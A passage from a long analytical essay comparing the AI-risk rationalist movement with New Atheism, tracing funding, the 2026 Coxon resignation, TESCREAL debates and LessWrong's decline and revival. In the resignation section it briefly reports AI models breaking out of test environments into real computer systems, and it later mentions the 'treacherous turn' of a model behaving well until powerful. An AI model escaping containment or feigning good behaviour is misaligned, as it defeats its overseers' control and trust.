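ChatGPT brought the argument to public attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months, but none did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a small San Francisco charity, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field.

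Open Philanthropy had given the charity about $5 million the year before, so the link between the movement's money and the statement is well documented. There is less evidence that the movement shaped the signers' opinions, because their signatures don't show who persuaded them. Hinton has said that the progress of language models changed his mind.

Governments responded within months. In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The British government also set up an institute to test new models, and Christiano became head of safety at its American counterpart in April 2024. *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices, and that staff at RAND, a research organisation that had received over $15 million from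 it in 2023, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The grants and posts are established facts, but it is less certain how much they changed the order, since many other groups had also lobbied the White House. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been candid with them. Helen Toner, one of the four, later gave examples. Many people assumed that fear of AI had influenced the decision, and newspapers described it as a coup by people who held that fear. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and another of the four, Tasha McCauley, had sat on the board of an effective altruist charity. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and both women lost their seats.

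Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They wanted an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without inspection. The book entered *The New York Times* bestseller list within two weeks. Many reviewers were unconvinced. *New Scientist* said AI was not going to kill everyone, and *The Atlantic* accused the two men of helping AI companies by exaggerating what AI could do. MacAskill, who shared much of their worry, thought the arguments were poor. But the book gave politicians and celebrities a short version of a case previously spread across hundreds of blog posts. In October, the Future of Life Institute collected signatures from people as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry for a ban on superintelligence.

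Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, also took up the subject. On 4 March 2026 he shared a video of his visit to AI experts in Silicon Valley, including Yudkowsky. Gyges (2026) reproduces the post in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, a hostile newsletter article, and infers that Yudkowsky was advising Sanders on policy, though the post shows only that the two had talked.

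### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on the early training of large models, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that his employer and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

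The report also mentions the usual suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon had an answer to that in an interview with Axios, published the next day as *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He said he had left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected the pressure of the race to make companies cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify going faster.

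So he was mainly making a forecast and describing what his colleagues believed, and his colleagues confirmed the description. Hubinger replied, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also admitted Anthropic had no plan yet. Such statements had become easier to believe after OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that models of theirs had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

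Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. According to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from the companies' staff and included politicians who rarely spoke about AI. Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, said he was working with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks.

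*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) listed the other proposals. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, wanted every AI system to have an off switch that a person could use. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for the special session. Others suggested a new committee on AI. The Republican leaders of the House showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. A senior Democrat who asked not to be named said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong".

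Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that on 23 September lawmakers led by Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry. By then Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, had already judged the window for passing any law before the elections "essentially shut". The forum's worry had reached the legislature as a proposal for a ban, which Yudkowsky had been requesting for years, but lawmakers had not yet voted on it.

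### Reporters look for the rationalists

Coxon had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and joined London's rationalists after university, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), an article based on a *Wall Street Journal* profile of him. He told the newspaper that he identified with the rationalists' way of thinking but not with some of their habits, such as polyamory. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, had encouraged him to resign during a walk in Berkeley.

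In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who wrote *The Extropian Creed*, called the resignation part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" by a movement that Coxon had belonged to before he joined either company. The profile supports part of this. Coxon had read about the danger years before he saw it at work, a friend encouraged him, and people who worked on AI safety spread his post within minutes. But friends who agree often support each other in these ways without a plan, so Goertzel would need evidence of one, such as messages arranging the campaign in advance.

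Josh Marshall, who runs the American political site Talking Points Memo, had been loosely aware of the movement but had seen no pressing need to learn more. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, he described its popular ideas as a mix of the absurd and the nonsensical, and said it gave him "a lot of pause" that so many people who predicted doom came from it. He added that this did not show AI was safe, which is the right way to treat the connection. If one community persuaded most of the people now giving warnings, a hundred of them are much weaker evidence than a hundred people who reached the same view separately, but where their views came from has no bearing on whether an AI really did break out of its test environment.

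### Six weeks

Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and that same month he published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. On 30 November, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

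This is a documented change in a leading company's behavior, and Anthropic's chief executive gave safety as the reason. The rationalists didn't necessarily cause the change, because customers, regulators and the security of a valuable product also gave the company reasons to be careful.

Some of the people closest to the movement thought Amodei's essay did not go far enough. Amodei had written that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, welcomed the essay but wanted companies to pause research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland thought making the risk very small would take many years.

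## How could pessimism keep a movement alive?

Apparently nobody has argued in print that pessimism is the reason the rationalists outlasted New Atheism. Writers have explained New Atheism's fall and the rationalists' survival separately, so the case has to be put together from accounts that mostly had other purposes. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is an EA Forum post, *5 historical case studies for an EA in decline* (2025), which describes effective altruism as having stopped growing after the FTX scandal and looks at earlier movements that had faced similar trouble. The five are New Atheism, the Saint-Simonians of nineteenth-century France, the American Technocracy movement, a religious campaign called Moral Re-Armament, and the early Quakers, who were the only ones to recover.

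One of these cases, the Technocracy movement, counts against the pessimism hypothesis. Its leader, Howard Scott, predicted in the 1930s that the North American economy would soon collapse and that engineers would have to take over. Newspapers covered the movement heavily for a few weeks in the winter of 1932–33, then lost interest. So expecting a disaster is not enough to keep a movement going.

### The difference that effort makes

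People have more reason to carry on if they expect their work to change the result. Anna thinks a serious effort would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80 percent to 10, a difference of 70 percentage points. Dawn, an imaginary New Atheist in 2010, gives religion a 90 percent chance of fading away by itself this century, and a 95 percent chance if atheists campaign against it. She expects the campaign to make a difference of 5 points. Ben expects the same difference from his work on AI, which he thinks will lower the risk from 80 percent to 75.

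Dawn is very optimistic and Ben is very pessimistic, yet they have equally little reason to give up their weekends. Anna has the most reason, because she expects things to go badly if nobody acts but is hopeful that acting will work. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander remembered New Atheism as a movement "certain of its own victory", which suggests that many of its members were like Dawn.

Ben could answer that 5 points is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. With 8 billion people alive, it comes to 400 million lives in expectation. He could also measure progress differently, as Yudkowsky proposed in a 2022 LessWrong post about dying with dignity. By then Yudkowsky thought humanity almost certainly wouldn't survive. He suggested that people judge their work by how much it improved the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, raising the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 counts as much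 as raising them from 1:10 to 2:10, because both double the odds. Someone who expects to die can therefore still make progress. The post appeared on April Fools' Day, and readers disagreed about how much of it was a joke.

### Five possible advantages

Fear of AI could also have helped the rationalists in less direct ways. Most of these depend partly on AI as a subject and not only on fear of it, so the last column of the table addresses whether AI optimists would have had the same advantage.

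| | New Atheism | Rationalists who fear AI | Would optimists about AI have it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Atheists became more accepted while religion slowly declined | Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe | Partly, since they still have to build one |
| Deadline | None | Many predicted dates, some very close | Yes, but missing it would be less serious |
| Work for members | Debates, blogs, rallies and some lawsuits | Research, policy jobs and large grants | Yes, mostly in companies |
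| Opponent | Believers and churches | A technology and, increasingly, the companies that build it | Mainly regulators and critics |
| News | Few new arguments about God | New AI models every few months | Yes |

### Unfinished work

Several atheists think their movement ran out of things to ask for. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher well known on LessWrong, commented on Alexander's essay that church and state in the United States were already "quite thoroughly separate". He could think of little left to demand except an end to churches' tax exemptions, which he found a feeble cause. The blog post *Atheist movement postmortems* similarly notes that Bush had gone, creationism had lost much of its power, and same-sex marriage was legal.

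If an unfinished task keeps a movement alive, organisations should last while they still have something to win and close once they have won it. The Freedom From Religion Foundation fits this pattern, since there are always more officials it could sue. But some organisations continue after they have won. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt founded a charity to fight polio, later called the March of Dimes. After Jonas Salk's vaccine arrived in 1955, its leaders decided to work on birth defects, and the charity still exists. It had a staff, volunteers all over the country and a proven way of raising money, so its leaders had good reason to find it another task. New Atheism had no central body that could choose a new task.

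Organisation may matter more to a movement than how people feel about the future. In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that people always have plenty of grievances, and that a movement's fortunes depend much more on money, staff and organisation. The people who feared AI had all three by the late 2010s. Pessimism may still have been the original cause of this, because donors such as Jaan Tallinn gave money out of fear of what AI would do.

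Friends matter too. In 1964 American students volunteered to spend the summer registering black voters in Mississippi, which was dangerous. The sociologist Doug McAdam later compared the volunteers who went with those who signed up but stayed at home. Both groups believed strongly in the cause, but those who went belonged to more political organisations and had closer ties to others who were going. The rationalists who shared houses in Berkeley had ties of this kind, while most readers of LessWrong did not.

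If jobs and friendships kept people in the movement, ordinary readers should have left first, and that is roughly what happened. LessWrong declined after 2013, when most of its readers neither worked in the field nor gave money to it, while the organisations that paid people to work on AI kept growing. Fear of AI may therefore have been much better at keeping a few hundred committed people involved than at keeping an audience.

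### Deadlines and news

A deadline makes it harder to put work off, but the rationalists' deadline was at first too distant to have had much effect. The typical respondent to LessWrong's early surveys expected the Singularity some sixty or seventy years later, and few people reorganise their lives around something so far off.

The predicted dates have since moved much closer. In a 2022 survey, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. When the organisers repeated the survey in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the date was 2047. Urgency therefore explains the movement's activity since ChatGPT better than it explains the movement's survival until then.

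AI also produces news. In the 2017 essay reprinted by Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander pointed out that opponents of Trump always had new tweets to discuss and campaigners for social justice always had another sexist celebrity. Most New Atheists went on discussing the kalam argument, a medieval proof that the universe must have had a cause. Coyne disagreed in Why Evolution Is True's *Once again is New Atheism dead* (2017), writing that Alexander might have been bored but plenty of other people were not. Defector's *The Ghosts of New Atheism Still Haunt Us* agrees with Alexander, since someone who doesn't believe in God has little more to say about their religious beliefs.

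Two years later, Alexander raised an objection to his own explanation. He argued that the arguments about abortion are also old and tired, yet everyone would be astonished if the main abortion-rights groups switched to campaigning against Brexit. The objection is weaker than it looks, because courts and legislatures keep changing abortion law, which gives campaigners fresh news even though the arguments stay the same.

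The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how the American public usually treats a problem. People discover it with alarm and expect a quick solution, then learn how much they would have to give up for it, get discouraged or bored, and move on to the next problem. A subject that keeps producing surprises might escape this cycle. If so, interest in AI risk should jump after each breakthrough and sag in between. It did jump after ChatGPT, but LessWrong was at its quietest in the mid-2010s, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go.

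Optimists also hear news of progress, so it can't show that pessimism was what helped. Pessimists may have an extra advantage, because they can find support for their view in almost any result. If a new model deceives its developers, pessimists can take that as confirmation of the danger. If it behaves perfectly, they can say it may be doing so only until it is powerful enough to turn on people, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Someone who reasons this way can explain away every test, like the man in Carl Sagan's example who claims to have a dragon in his garage.

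Yudkowsky himself explained in 2007 why this is a mistake. Suppose you put the chance of disaster at 50 percent and think the next model is equally likely to behave well or badly. If bad behaviour would raise your estimate to 60 percent, good behaviour has to lower it to 40, because your current estimate should be the average of the two. The drop can be much smaller if you think a dangerous AI would also behave well in tests, but then you should already have thought good behaviour more likely than bad. A community that follows this rule should become a little less worried each time a model passes a test it might have failed.

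### A threat without voters

The New Atheists criticised people, including members of minorities that progressives wanted to protect. Warnings about AI didn't target any religious or political group, which made it easier for people with very different politics to worry about it together. In LessWrong's 2011 survey, liberals and libertarians each made up about a third of the respondents, and about a quarter were socialists.

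The social psychologist Fabio Sani, who studied the Church of England's split over women priests, found that people tend to leave a group when they think a change betrays what the group essentially is. Atheists had this kind of disagreement over whether their movement stood for social justice. Rationalists risk a similar split over whether someone who fears superintelligence can work for a company that is trying to build it. Coxon decided he couldn't, while many of his former colleagues think careful people should be the ones to build it. If the choice of opponent protected the rationalists, quarrels about race and gender should have driven away fewer of them than quarrels about AI companies, but nobody seems to have counted the departures.

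But a movement without a human enemy loses a powerful motive. In 2008 Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined the results of many studies of protest and found that people were more likely to take part if they thought their group had suffered an injustice, if they expected protest to work and if they identified with the group. An injustice requires somebody to blame, and a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet hasn't wronged anybody. This may be one reason the New Atheists became a mass movement and the rationalists didn't.

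That is changing now that AI companies are rich and famous. Campaigners can accuse AI executives of gambling with other people's lives. That accusation could attract many more supporters, and it could also bring in the party politics that the rationalists mostly avoided.

### What fear does to people

Experiments on frightening messages mostly don't support Pinker's worry that constant warnings make people give up. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined more than a hundred studies, many of them about health. On average, the messages moved people somewhat towards doing what the researchers recommended. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something about the danger.

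Good news can make people less willing to act. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) told some people that global carbon emissions had stopped growing and others that emissions were rising fast. Those who got the good news were less distressed, and less distressed people were less willing to do anything about climate change. Something similar may have happened to New Atheists who read that religion was disappearing.

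Both results support Anna's combination of a serious danger and something useful to do about it. However, the experiments measured what people thought or did soon after reading a message. They don't show the effect of staying frightened for fifteen years, which may exhaust someone who finds a short warning motivating.

### A religion without God?

Some scholars of religion are not surprised that people form lasting groups around the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end times. He found that both sets of writers feel alienated in the world as it is, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to live there in purified bodies. In the technological version, people upload their minds into machines and stop ageing. An extract from one of his later books, published in ThePrint as *Science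 borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, traces technology's promise of salvation back to Christian theology.

The best-known authors Geraci discussed were Moravec and Kurzweil, who expected intelligent machines to bring something close to paradise. His comparison therefore fits cheerful transhumanists at least as well as Yudkowsky. If the story of a transformed world attracts and keeps people, it can do so without much fear of extinction.

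An anthropologist who studied both transhumanists and rationalists found anxiety in each group. In March 2016, about 60 people met for a transhumanist conference at a British university. One speaker called for an end to all suffering, through changes that would make people happier from birth, and told the academics in the audience to do more than write journal articles. When the anthropologist suggested to some of the transhumanists that their search for an ultimate good sounded like theology, they strongly denied it. AlphaGo was playing its match that week, and another speaker was delighted by the result because he had won a bet on when it would happen, while people on Twitter wrote that they were scared. The anthropologist compared the conference with the panic on LessWrong over Roko's basilisk, which had reminded some users of what they heard about hell in Sunday school. The transhumanists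 were hopeful and the LessWrong users were frightened, but both groups were unhappy with the present and urged people to act.

There is some evidence that rationalism fills a gap left by religion. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 84 percent of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only about 30 percent came from families without any. Most of the others had presumably left a religion or grown up around one. But many New Atheists had similar backgrounds, and their movement did not last.

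It is also unclear whether copying religious habits helps a secular group survive. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) examined 83 communes founded in the United States in the nineteenth century. The religious communes lasted longer than the secular ones, and the religious communes that demanded the most of their members, such as by banning alcohol or controlling dress, lasted longest. Strict rules made no clear difference to how long the secular communes lasted.

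*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) divides the traditional apocalypse story into six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuer is the researcher who solves the alignment problem. Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, and concludes from the similarities that the warnings about AI are "of less concern in the making of policy".

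A warning that resembles a religious story about the end of the world may still be correct. Thelot's own example of a rescue without God is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last moment. A warning about an asteroid would fit most of the six stages, but astronomers would still have to calculate its orbit to find out whether it was going to hit. NASA tested this kind of rescue in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which changed the asteroid's orbit.

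The similarity does affect how much weight to give other people's beliefs. Suppose you put the danger from AI at 10 percent and then learn that many clever people are convinced of it. If they had an 80 percent chance of being convinced when the danger is real, but only a 5 percent chance when it isn't, your estimate should rise to 64 percent. But people may like stories about the end of the world so much that the second figure is 50 percent, in which case your estimate should rise only to 15 percent. So the religious explanation can make the believers' opinions much weaker evidence, but it can't bring the estimate below the 10 percent you started with.

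### Candles in December

The rationalists have something close to a church service. Raymond Arnold, who later joined the team that runs LessWrong, organised their first winter solstice celebration in New York in 2011, and groups in other cities took up the idea. People sing together and listen to speeches while the organisers gradually put out the lights. At the darkest point, somebody speaks about death or about what humanity could lose. Then the lights come back on and people sing about the future. Early ceremonies included a reading adapted from *Beyond the Reach of God*, and a favourite song is Arnold's "Brighter Than Today".

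The ceremony is closer to Anna's view than to Ben's, since the speakers ask people to work for a good ending but promise nothing. It lets people who share a fear admit it to each other, and afterwards they have friends who would notice if they left the movement.

Atheists without any particular fear of extinction tried something similar. Two British comedians, Sanderson Jones and Pippa Evans, started the Sunday Assembly in London in 2013, with pop songs and talks in place of hymns and sermons. It grew to about 70 congregations in three years, then shrank to about 40 by 2019. So singing together without God is not enough to keep a group growing. A shared danger may have helped sustain the solstice gatherings, but it is also much easier to hold one event a year than to find speakers and volunteers every month.

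The community did not meet everybody's spiritual needs. The New Atlantis article *Rational Magic* describes "postrationalists", who became disillusioned with rationalism and in some cases turned to myth and the esoteric. One man in the article had lost his traditional Christian faith in what felt like a vision, and later ran a rationalist reading group.

### The TESCREAL critique

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have made the most hostile version of the comparison with religion. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to extropianism, and longtermism is the view that how people's actions affect the far future is among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres has called these movements together a new secular religion whose followers want to build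 heaven themselves.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century British and American eugenics. They think racism and contempt for disabled people are still common among those building it, and that talk of "safety" helps those people avoid responsibility for the harm AI does now. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly, instead of one machine that can supposedly do everything.

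This has some historical support. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, and he wrote his racist email while he was on the extropians' list. But a movement with this history can still be right about AI. The history is a better reason to ask who should decide what AI is for than to conclude that AI is safe.

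Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, replied in the magazine *Asterisk* with *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which grants that the label can be useful. A medieval peasant would notice that Democrats and Republicans, who see themselves as opponents, both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built as fast as possible, both assume that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting all of them. Plenty of effective altruists, for example, fear AI but don't want to become posthuman.

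Brennan answers the charge that the community is a religion by pointing out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. Brennan is "all for religion" if working together for a better world makes a community one.

Torres mainly worries that people who expect a paradise will sacrifice anyone to reach it. Rationalists discuss arguments that seem to justify terrible things for the sake of a huge future population. Brennan says most of them refuse to follow such arguments to the end. They call this "getting off the crazy train", though they find it hard to explain why they get off where they do. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Anyone who believes that AI could kill everybody within thirty years has reason to worry about it, even if they care only about people alive today. Torres also supports a moratorium on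 AI research, so the two sides want some of the same policies. But Brennan's essay hardly mentions eugenics and leaves that part of the critique mostly unanswered.

Torres's history shows how pessimism about a technology can lead someone to support it. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Torres recalls discovering Kurzweil's work around 2006 and being horrified that Kurzweil gave humanity only a better than even chance of surviving the coming technologies. Torres thought the obvious answer was not to develop them. But Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* gradually convinced Torres that nothing could stop them, and Torres embraced the Singularity and later worked as a research assistant on the book's sequel. Torres now rejects the idea that the technology is inevitable and is founding an institute to oppose TESCREAL, and hopes to influence the young progressives who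 won seats in Congress in November 2026.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that the people who promote AI and the people who fear it have common origins. The science writer Adam Becker goes further and, according to Religion News Service, thinks both groups serve the same interests, because warnings that AI will be all-powerful also make it sound worth buying. If they are right about the common origins, the movement has an optimistic branch as well as a pessimistic one, and both are doing well. Both believe that AI will matter more than almost anything else, and that belief may have kept them going.

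### When the prophecy hasn't failed

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, told a small group of followers that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December and that a flying saucer would rescue them. The psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues sent observers to join the group in secret. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that when no flood came, the most committed members believed more firmly and began looking for converts. Critics of many movements have used this as proof that no evidence will change a true believer's mind.

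Festinger's unsealed papers undermine the study. In 2025 Thomas Kelly used them to show that the group had already looked for converts before the date, that its members soon gave up the belief, and that the observers had influenced what happened. In a larger case, tens of thousands of Americans expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, a date calculated by followers of the preacher William Miller. Most left the movement when Christ did not return. A minority decided that the date had been right but that the event had taken place in heaven, and some of them founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

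Some of Yudkowsky's forecasts from 1999 failed, but few people had organised their lives around the dates he gave. The rationalists have never agreed on a date for the end of the world, and nobody would survive it to confirm that they were right.

Meanwhile, AI has improved faster than most people expected. In 2022 Yudkowsky and Christiano publicly gave their probabilities that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent and Christiano 8 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, someone who had trusted their views of AI progress equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one.

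Miller's followers had nothing like this. We can therefore learn little from studies of failed prophecy about a group whose predictions of new abilities keep coming true while the disaster it predicts has neither happened nor passed its date. Such a group risks treating its correct predictions of progress as evidence for the disaster too. Kurzweil also predicted rapid progress and expected it to end wonderfully, so the progress alone doesn't favour Yudkowsky's ending over Kurzweil's. Evidence about the ending has to come from how AI systems behave, such as whether they pursue aims their makers didn't intend and whether the makers can correct them.

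A long stall in AI progress would be the closest thing to a failed prophecy. If most rationalists then moved on to other subjects, the steady supply of news and jobs had probably been holding them together. If they predicted a later date and carried on as before, they would look much more like the Adventists.

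## What speaks against pessimism as the explanation?

Starting in 2012, LessWrong lost traffic and its best-known writers, and it nearly closed, even though Yudkowsky and his colleagues were as worried about AI as ever. If fear of AI held the rationalists together, the site should have thrived while its leading members were afraid.

### A website that nearly closed

In mid-2014 a LessWrong user charted the site's activity in *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion* and found that the number of posts had been falling since 2011. Page views began a general decline in early 2012, according to *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*. By 2015, in the EA Forum's account, activity was a fraction of its earlier level. That December, only seven people had earned more than 100 points from other users' votes in the past month. Scott Alexander, who had left for his own blog, called most of the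 people still there a "pack of unquiet spirits" haunting a site its founders had abandoned. *LessWrong 2.0*, the post that quoted him, proposed either rebuilding the site or closing it to new posts, and leaned heavily towards closing it.

The same post compared LessWrong to a booster rocket, which lifts its payload and then falls away. Yudkowsky's institute now had money and publicity, so he could do research instead of writing to attract supporters. The post also suggested that there was "only so much to say about rationality", and that people had said it by 2012. New Atheists similarly ran out of new arguments about God.

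Other members blamed the decline on more personal success. Many of the keenest users had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, and one explained that it was easier to bring up a subject when roommates came downstairs than to write an essay about it. Another wondered whether a website that teaches people to win will inevitably see them leave once they have something better to do than argue online. Members also quarrelled, and in July 2014 the moderators banned a user for mass-downvoting certain people's posts. Some of the decline may have had little to do with the site itself. *Wikipedia pageviews* points out that LessWrong's traffic peaked at about the same time as Wikipedia's, and mentions Facebook as a possible cause.

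None of these explanations for the decline requires anyone to have become less afraid. The founders left partly because their fear led them to other work. Most readers had come for other topics. The three most viewed posts of the site's first eight years were "Don't Get Offended", "How to Be Happy" and "How to Beat Procrastination", and none of the top twenty was mainly about the danger from AI. So the decline shows that the founders' fear wasn't enough to keep an audience that mostly didn't share it, not that frightened people gave up.

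### The relaunch

In 2016 a few members, including Anna Salamon of CFAR, began trying to revive the site. According to Timelines Wiki, a new version with a full-time paid team opened to the public on 20 September 2017.

Activity on LessWrong recovered slowly. In 2018 a user posted graphs of the site's activity in *History of LessWrong*. One commenter found it curious that the relaunch had hardly affected them, and another agreed that it had little effect on the number of comments. A year later *Data analysis of LW* found more new users reading and voting each month than ever before, but fewer new users commenting. By 2021 activity had recovered and was steady.

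The team became a nonprofit called Lightcone Infrastructure that year. Its 2024 appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, put activity on almost every measure at four to five times the 2017 level and about twice the old peak. These figures imply that activity in 2017 was still 40 to 50 percent of the old peak, so the site had shrunk badly but was still active. Many measures reached a new peak in 2023 and then fell.

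Traffic rose again in 2025, when almost twice as many people visited as in 2024. Lightcone Infrastructure counted 4.2 million users and 22 million page views. The old site had averaged about 6.6 million page views a year.

Not every visitor to LessWrong is a member, though. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that AI chatbots were sending hundreds or thousands of people to the site every day. People were also submitting more than three times as much new material as before, but much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated writing, and moderators had far more text to deal with.

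The site's subject matter also changed. In 2021 none of its main topics made up more than 30 percent of posts, according to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022). From April 2022 the number of posts about AI rose sharply while the other topics stayed level, and much of the time the front page was almost entirely about AI. By August 2026 LessWrong listed 20,017 posts under AI and 5,966 under rationality, with some posts under both.

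| Years | LessWrong | Advances in AI | Money and staff | Yudkowsky's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | Grows quickly | Few that the public noticed | Small gifts, volunteers | Worried, hopes to build a safe AI |
| 2012–15 | Falls far below its peak | Programs learn to recognise images | Institutes get more money, the site gets little attention | Just as worried |
| 2016–17 | Very quiet, then relaunched | AlphaGo; the transformer | First big foundation grants; paid team for the site | Starts new research |
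| 2018–21 | Recovers, then steady | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Paid team continues | Says its research has largely failed |
| 2022–23 | AI posts surge; many measures peak | DALL-E 2, ChatGPT, GPT-4 | FTX's money arrives and disappears | "Death With Dignity" |
| 2024–25 | Dips, then record traffic | Models that reason at length and act as agents | Several big funders withdraw | Campaigns for a treaty |

### What changed when the numbers changed

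The institute was afraid throughout the years in the table, so its fear can't explain why the site shrank in some years and grew in others.

Funding explains only part of LessWrong's decline and recovery. Between 2012 and 2016 donors gave much more than before to work on AI risk, but the money went to institutes and the site kept shrinking. It recovered after a paid team was hired. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site, later spent about $10.5 million in a year of heavy support from FTX, most of it on renovating a conference campus in Berkeley, and then made deep cuts. In December 2025, at the end of the busiest year in the site's history, Lightcone warned that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. A small paid staff may be necessary, since the site declined without one, but readership has not followed the size of the budget.

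In the early years, jobs at research institutes drew the people who wrote the best posts away from LessWrong. But by 2022, training programmes for AI safety researchers were producing newcomers, who posted their work there.

Better software seems to have mattered less than good writing. Former users who answered a survey about what would bring them back overwhelmingly asked for better posts. The team's most useful change may have been the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for research that opened in 2018. Lightcone estimates that learning the field from public writing took more than 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020. Lightcone was asking for donations when it published these numbers, but Rohin Shah, a researcher who later worked at DeepMind, had already given the forum modest, believable praise in 2020, writing that it improved the field's teaching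 materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

Progress in AI fits the surge of 2022 and 2023 well but the earlier years badly. The breakthrough in image recognition came just as the decline began, and AlphaGo's victory came when the site was nearly empty. Perhaps progress helps a forum only when ordinary people can see it for themselves, as they could with ChatGPT, and when the forum is working well enough to take in newcomers.

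The effect of the darker tone is hard to separate from that of the AI advances announced around the same time. Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity" on 1 April 2022. Google announced PaLM, then its most capable language model, on 4 April, and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 on 6 April. Posts about AI jumped that month. Monthly totals can't show which event caused the jump, and it may have taken all three.

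The Effective Altruism Forum offers a rough comparison with LessWrong, since it had paid staff, many of the same readers and the same news about AI. *EA EDA* (2024) found that AI safety became the forum's biggest subject in 2023, yet overall engagement fell that year and again in 2024. The FTX scandal probably hurt the forum more than LessWrong, because the forum had much closer ties to Sam Bankman-Fried. Fear of AI and exciting news about it were not enough to prevent the decline.

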